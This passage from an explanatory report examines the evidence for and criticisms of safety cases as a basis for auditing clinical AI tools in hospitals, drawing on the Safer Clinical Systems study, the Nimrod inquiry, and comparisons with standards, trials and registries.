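| Hazards or ways to fail | 22 | 5–99 | 11 |
| High-risk hazards | 7.5 | 4–36 | 8 |
| Measures for tracking safety | 5.5 | 3–13 | 12 |

None of the 13 made a clear claim that the pathway was safe and backed it with a strong argument. The teams were much better at describing hazards than at showing that their controls worked, and some listed project activities instead of making a safety claim. No site explicitly discussed whether it had reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable, although the programme expected sites to do so. One team reported 99 ways its pathway could fail and concluded that reliability was still unacceptable and the pathway needed a radical redesign. This failed as a safety case but gave the board an honest account of the danger.

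Participants valued the early steps most. Mapping the pathway and talking to colleagues revealed hazards nobody had noticed, and one participant was surprised to learn what people actually did in a hospital where the staff had worked for years. Some teams also used the document to get managers' attention, and one told its board that its own processes were unsafe.

Many hazards stayed uncontrolled because the people who found them could not fix them. The teams could often deal with poor communication or unclear responsibilities, but not with staffing levels or incompatible computer systems. For those they often relied on training and written procedures, which are weak controls. Hospital boards could not solve some of these problems either, because they required money and cooperation from across the health service.

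Senior leaders also had to choose between fixing hazards in a safety case and fixing problems that had already harmed someone. One compared this to councils that wait for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing. Another feared that a safety case would draw money to one part of the hospital while worse problems elsewhere went unfunded. A third thought nobody would read hundreds of safety cases. That worry applies to AI too, since the average NHS trust already has about a hundred digital tools.

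The study is good evidence of what makes safety cases hard to write and act on, but it could not establish whether they made care safer, because the outcome data were poor and statistical checks did not support some of the improvements that sites claimed. Liberati and colleagues also warn that hospitals might respond differently if a regulator were involved.

An AI tool's safety case may be easier to write than a clinical pathway's, because the tool has clearer boundaries and its manufacturer should already have analysed part of the risk. But staff still can't control every hazard. At Hospital H, for example, patients with a missed collapsed lung depend on weekend staffing, which the head of radiology may have no power to increase. For each uncontrolled hazard, the auditor should find out who could control it and whether that person has seen the finding.

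### The record in other industries

Safety cases have been used for longer outside healthcare, but the evidence there is not much better. In their review of six industries, Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. An evaluation of Britain's rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Serious train accidents declined after the railways adopted safety cases, but they were already declining, and the railways were privatised at the same time. Makers of civil aircraft do not have to produce safety cases for certification, yet accidents are extremely rare. However, a study of oil and gas companies in Australia and New Zealand found that the industry still considered safety cases the most effective approach, despite shortcomings in practice.

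In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins ask whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good in other safety work. They found little serious research on the question and call the evidence base "poor". The main earlier review, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, tested seven claims about assurance cases against published work and interviews with experts. According to the summary in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025), the claim that assurance cases succeed where they are suitable was "well-founded historically and by expert consensus", though consensus among people who use a method is weak evidence that it beats the alternatives. The claim that assurance cases offer an efficient route to certification got only a "maybe", once an organisation has experience with them.

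Sujan and Habli give two reasons for the lack of proof that safety cases work. Disasters such as the loss of an aircraft are too rare for meaningful statistics, and advocates seldom explain how a safety case should produce its benefits. Healthcare is better placed to study the effect because harm is common enough to count. The FDA had tens of thousands of reports about infusion pumps from before it recommended safety cases and could have compared them with later reports, but as of 2021 nobody had evaluated the effect on adverse events.

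Prescriptive regulation, the main alternative to safety cases, also lacks experimental evidence that it works. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" means. Rushby, in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, makes a similar point about DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which seems to work, though nobody fully understands why. The lack of experiments is therefore a reason for modesty about safety cases, but not for preferring prescriptive regulation.

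Researchers could test whether safety cases improve audits more easily than whether they save lives. They could plant ten faults in the file for an AI tool, give the file to 40 auditors, and give half of them a safety case as well. If the auditors with the safety case found no more faults than the others, the argument for basing audits on safety cases would be much weaker.

Sujan and colleagues recommend that hospitals first use safety cases to set out their risks, and leave formal proof of acceptable safety for later. The results from the nine hospitals support this, since the teams could describe risks but struggled to argue that they had controlled them. But a hospital may already be using an AI tool on patients, and someone has to decide now whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor can report separately on whether the hospital has described its risks fairly and whether its evidence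 supports the claim that the tool is safe enough.

Hospitals will describe their risks fairly only if they will not be punished for it. Sujan and colleagues say that hospitals need regulators to assure them of this. Otherwise, a hospital with 99 honest entries in its hazard log could look worse than one with five.

An Australian report that Sujan and Habli cite lists five conditions for safety cases to succeed: an established way of managing hazards, a legal duty to make the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, workforce involvement, and a general duty of care on the operator. Most health systems do not meet them all. In England, no outside body routinely reads hospitals' safety cases, so even strong results from the oil industry might not apply to healthcare.

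### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a safety case in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people who start from that conclusion will look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore the rest. She has suggested that this confirmation bias spreads to regulators, who adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging it.

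In *NYTimes* (2014), an online discussion among safety specialists on The System Safety Mailing List, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, it does not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator. The question was fair, but the example is weaker now because, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised the regulator for delegating too much of its work to Boeing. Bias is a danger in any approval system, with or without safety cases.

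Habli and colleagues accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases. They reject as a false premise the criticism that engineers write safety cases only after development is over. But Hawkins, one of those colleagues, acknowledges in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that people sometimes do leave the safety case until the end. By then it is too late to influence the design, and there is more pressure to show that the finished product is safe.

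Hawkins proposes building the argument one layer at a time. After writing each layer, the team looks for challenges to it and addresses them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the safety case, and the team updates it when the system or its use changes. This should make it harder to ignore unfavorable evidence, but Hawkins illustrates the method on a simplified insulin pump and does not test whether teams that use the method find more problems.

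An auditor can check for signs of bias by comparing early and late versions of the hazard log. If the team rated every risk acceptable in the first draft and never added a control, it may only have been documenting a decision already made. The prostate team judged all eight of its risks acceptable without further controls. The hospital had already added contextual launch, so the work was more than a formality, but an auditor should still ask what would have made the team reject the tool.

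### When paperwork replaces thinking

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but it had missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and his later *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes.

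Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The inquiry, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a matter of paperwork and ticking boxes. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. It describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

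The inquiry, however, concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Nobody can test that judgement, but it is a criticism of how people did the work, not of the method. Haddon-Cave did not recommend abandoning safety cases. In his 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the Ministry of Defence's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations and its plans for a new approach to safety cases.

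Still, a method that fails when people are rushed or complacent is a poor fit for hospitals where one safety officer covers dozens of tools. In healthcare, people might assume a tool is "safe anyway" because it already has a certificate or because other hospitals have used it for years. An auditor can test whether a safety case is only a paper exercise by asking frontline staff about the controls. For example, the hazard log may list a rule that radiographers phone the radiologist when a child's scan enters the adult queue. If the radiographers have never heard of the rule, they aren't applying the control.

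### Hazards nobody imagined

A safety case can cover only hazards that somebody has thought of. Better methods help people identify more hazards, as the hospital teams found when they mapped their pathways, but no method can show that a list of hazards is complete.

Two teams working separately can at least roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed, with a calculation that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team lists 12 hazards for the head CT tool and the other lists 10, with six on both lists. Together they have found 16, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, so about four are still missing. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher.

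The estimate does not identify the missing hazards. To find them, the hospital needs sources that do not depend on anyone's list, such as incident reports and records of deaths from any cause. A safety case should also include controls that work against unforeseen problems, such as a quick way to switch the tool off and return to the old routine.

### Staff, workload and organisation

Another criticism is that safety cases for AI concentrate on the technology. *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023) describes the use of safety cases for NHS software as having a narrow technological focus and little organisational support. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 demonstration projects on the safety of AI, robots and autonomous systems, seven of them in health and social care. It examines whether the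 projects took a "human-centred" approach, which looks at how people, tasks, equipment and organisation affect one another, and where that approach could have helped.

By their count, only one of the 22 projects, on an AI tool for the Welsh Ambulance Service, applied a method for understanding the wider work system. The team used the SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) framework, which has six elements, to guide its observations and interviews of staff. The questions in the table apply these elements to the head CT tool.

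| Element | A question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| People | Do temporary radiologists know what the tool cannot detect? |
| Tasks | What do staff stop doing when the tool reorders the list? |
| Tools and technology | Does the flag appear on the screen that the radiologist is using? |
| Organisation | Who covers the list when two radiologists are off sick? |
| Physical environment | Can the on-call doctor see the alerts from another building? |
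| External environment | Do national waiting-time targets push staff to trust the tool? |

Preston and colleagues say that the AI Clinician project could have examined the work system at several stages of AMLAS. The criticism is fair because a nurse with too many patients might not have time to question a dose that looks wrong.

The count of one in 22 may be too harsh. The paper's table includes a medication project that "focused on the clinical system rather than the technology itself", and some other projects used methods that consider people and machines together. Preston and colleagues also judged the projects afterwards by their own definition, without showing that a wider analysis would have found specific hazards. Their objection is to the scope that safety case authors choose, and the method allows those authors to include staffing or workload. The hospital teams did include staffing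 but found that they could not change it.

### Who pays for the argument

The organisation that pays for a safety case usually wants it to succeed. Sujan and colleagues warn that a chemical company might hire consultants to write a standard report, and the people who run the site would learn little about its dangers. A hospital could have the same problem if it used a template from the AI tool's supplier.

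Hiring an independent adviser does not solve the problem on its own. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that BAE Systems bore "substantial responsibility" for the failure, which QinetiQ's involvement did not prevent. Before work begins, a hospital can reduce the pressure on its auditors by agreeing the fee, the tests and their right to report to the board, so that they lose nothing by reporting a bad result.

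Conflicts of interest can also affect research on the method. The Health Foundation, a charity, paid for both the Safer Clinical Systems programme and its evaluation, though the findings were not favourable. Several of the researchers who have examined whether safety cases work also helped develop methods for writing them. They have acknowledged the lack of evidence and called for experiments, which researchers with no stake in the results should carry out.

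### Fixed standards, trials and registries

An auditor could rely on other kinds of assurance, and each covers some of the gaps in a safety case.

| Alternative | What it catches that a safety case can miss | What a safety case catches that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | A known hazard that the author forgot or argued away | Hazards that are new, or specific to one hospital |
| Clinical trial | The overall effect on patients, including harm from unforeseen hazards | Rare failures, and differences between the trial and this hospital |
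| Registry of outcomes | Rare or slow harm in everyday use | Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone |

An advantage of fixed standards is that an author cannot argue away a requirement. Rushby (2016) notes that aviation's software standard seems to work, since no aircraft incidents had resulted from programmers implementing the software incorrectly. Several had resulted from faulty requirements that programmers had implemented correctly. Similarly, a medical AI developer could meet a standard by testing a model properly, even if the test did not measure what patients need.

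Standards are also slow to change. According to Rushby, the last revision of the aviation standard took ten years. Winstead suggests that standards are still enough for a familiar, simple product whose failure would do little harm. A hospital can combine standards with a safety case, for instance by using standards for electrical safety and a safety case for the model and the people who use it.

Clinical trials measure what happens to patients, which no argument can do. If researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without a tool, the result includes every effect of the tool, including those nobody predicted. But trials can miss serious, uncommon harm. Suppose that 20% of patients with a bleed in the head die within 30 days, and that a flaw in how staff use the head CT tool raises this to 22%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 6,500 patients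 with bleeds in each group. If 2% of scans show a bleed, researchers would have to scan about 650,000 people in total.

A trial tests a particular version of an AI system in particular hospitals. Applying its result to another hospital requires an argument that the patients, staffing and software are similar enough, and a safety case is a good place to make it. An auditor who finds a trial cited as evidence should check these similarities before considering its main result.

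**Registries** collect outcomes from many hospitals during ordinary care. A registry of 100 hospitals, each with 200 bleeds a year, would record 20,000 bleeds a year. If half the hospitals used the head CT tool, the registry would reach the 13,000 patients needed in about eight months. The comparison would be less reliable than a trial, because hospitals that buy the tool may also have newer scanners or more radiologists, and patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. It would also depend on accurate records of which version each hospital used.

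Registries detect harm only after patients have suffered it. They can also miss it if nobody records the right outcome. A registry that counted only deaths, for example, would not include a patient who survived a missed bleed with permanent brain damage.
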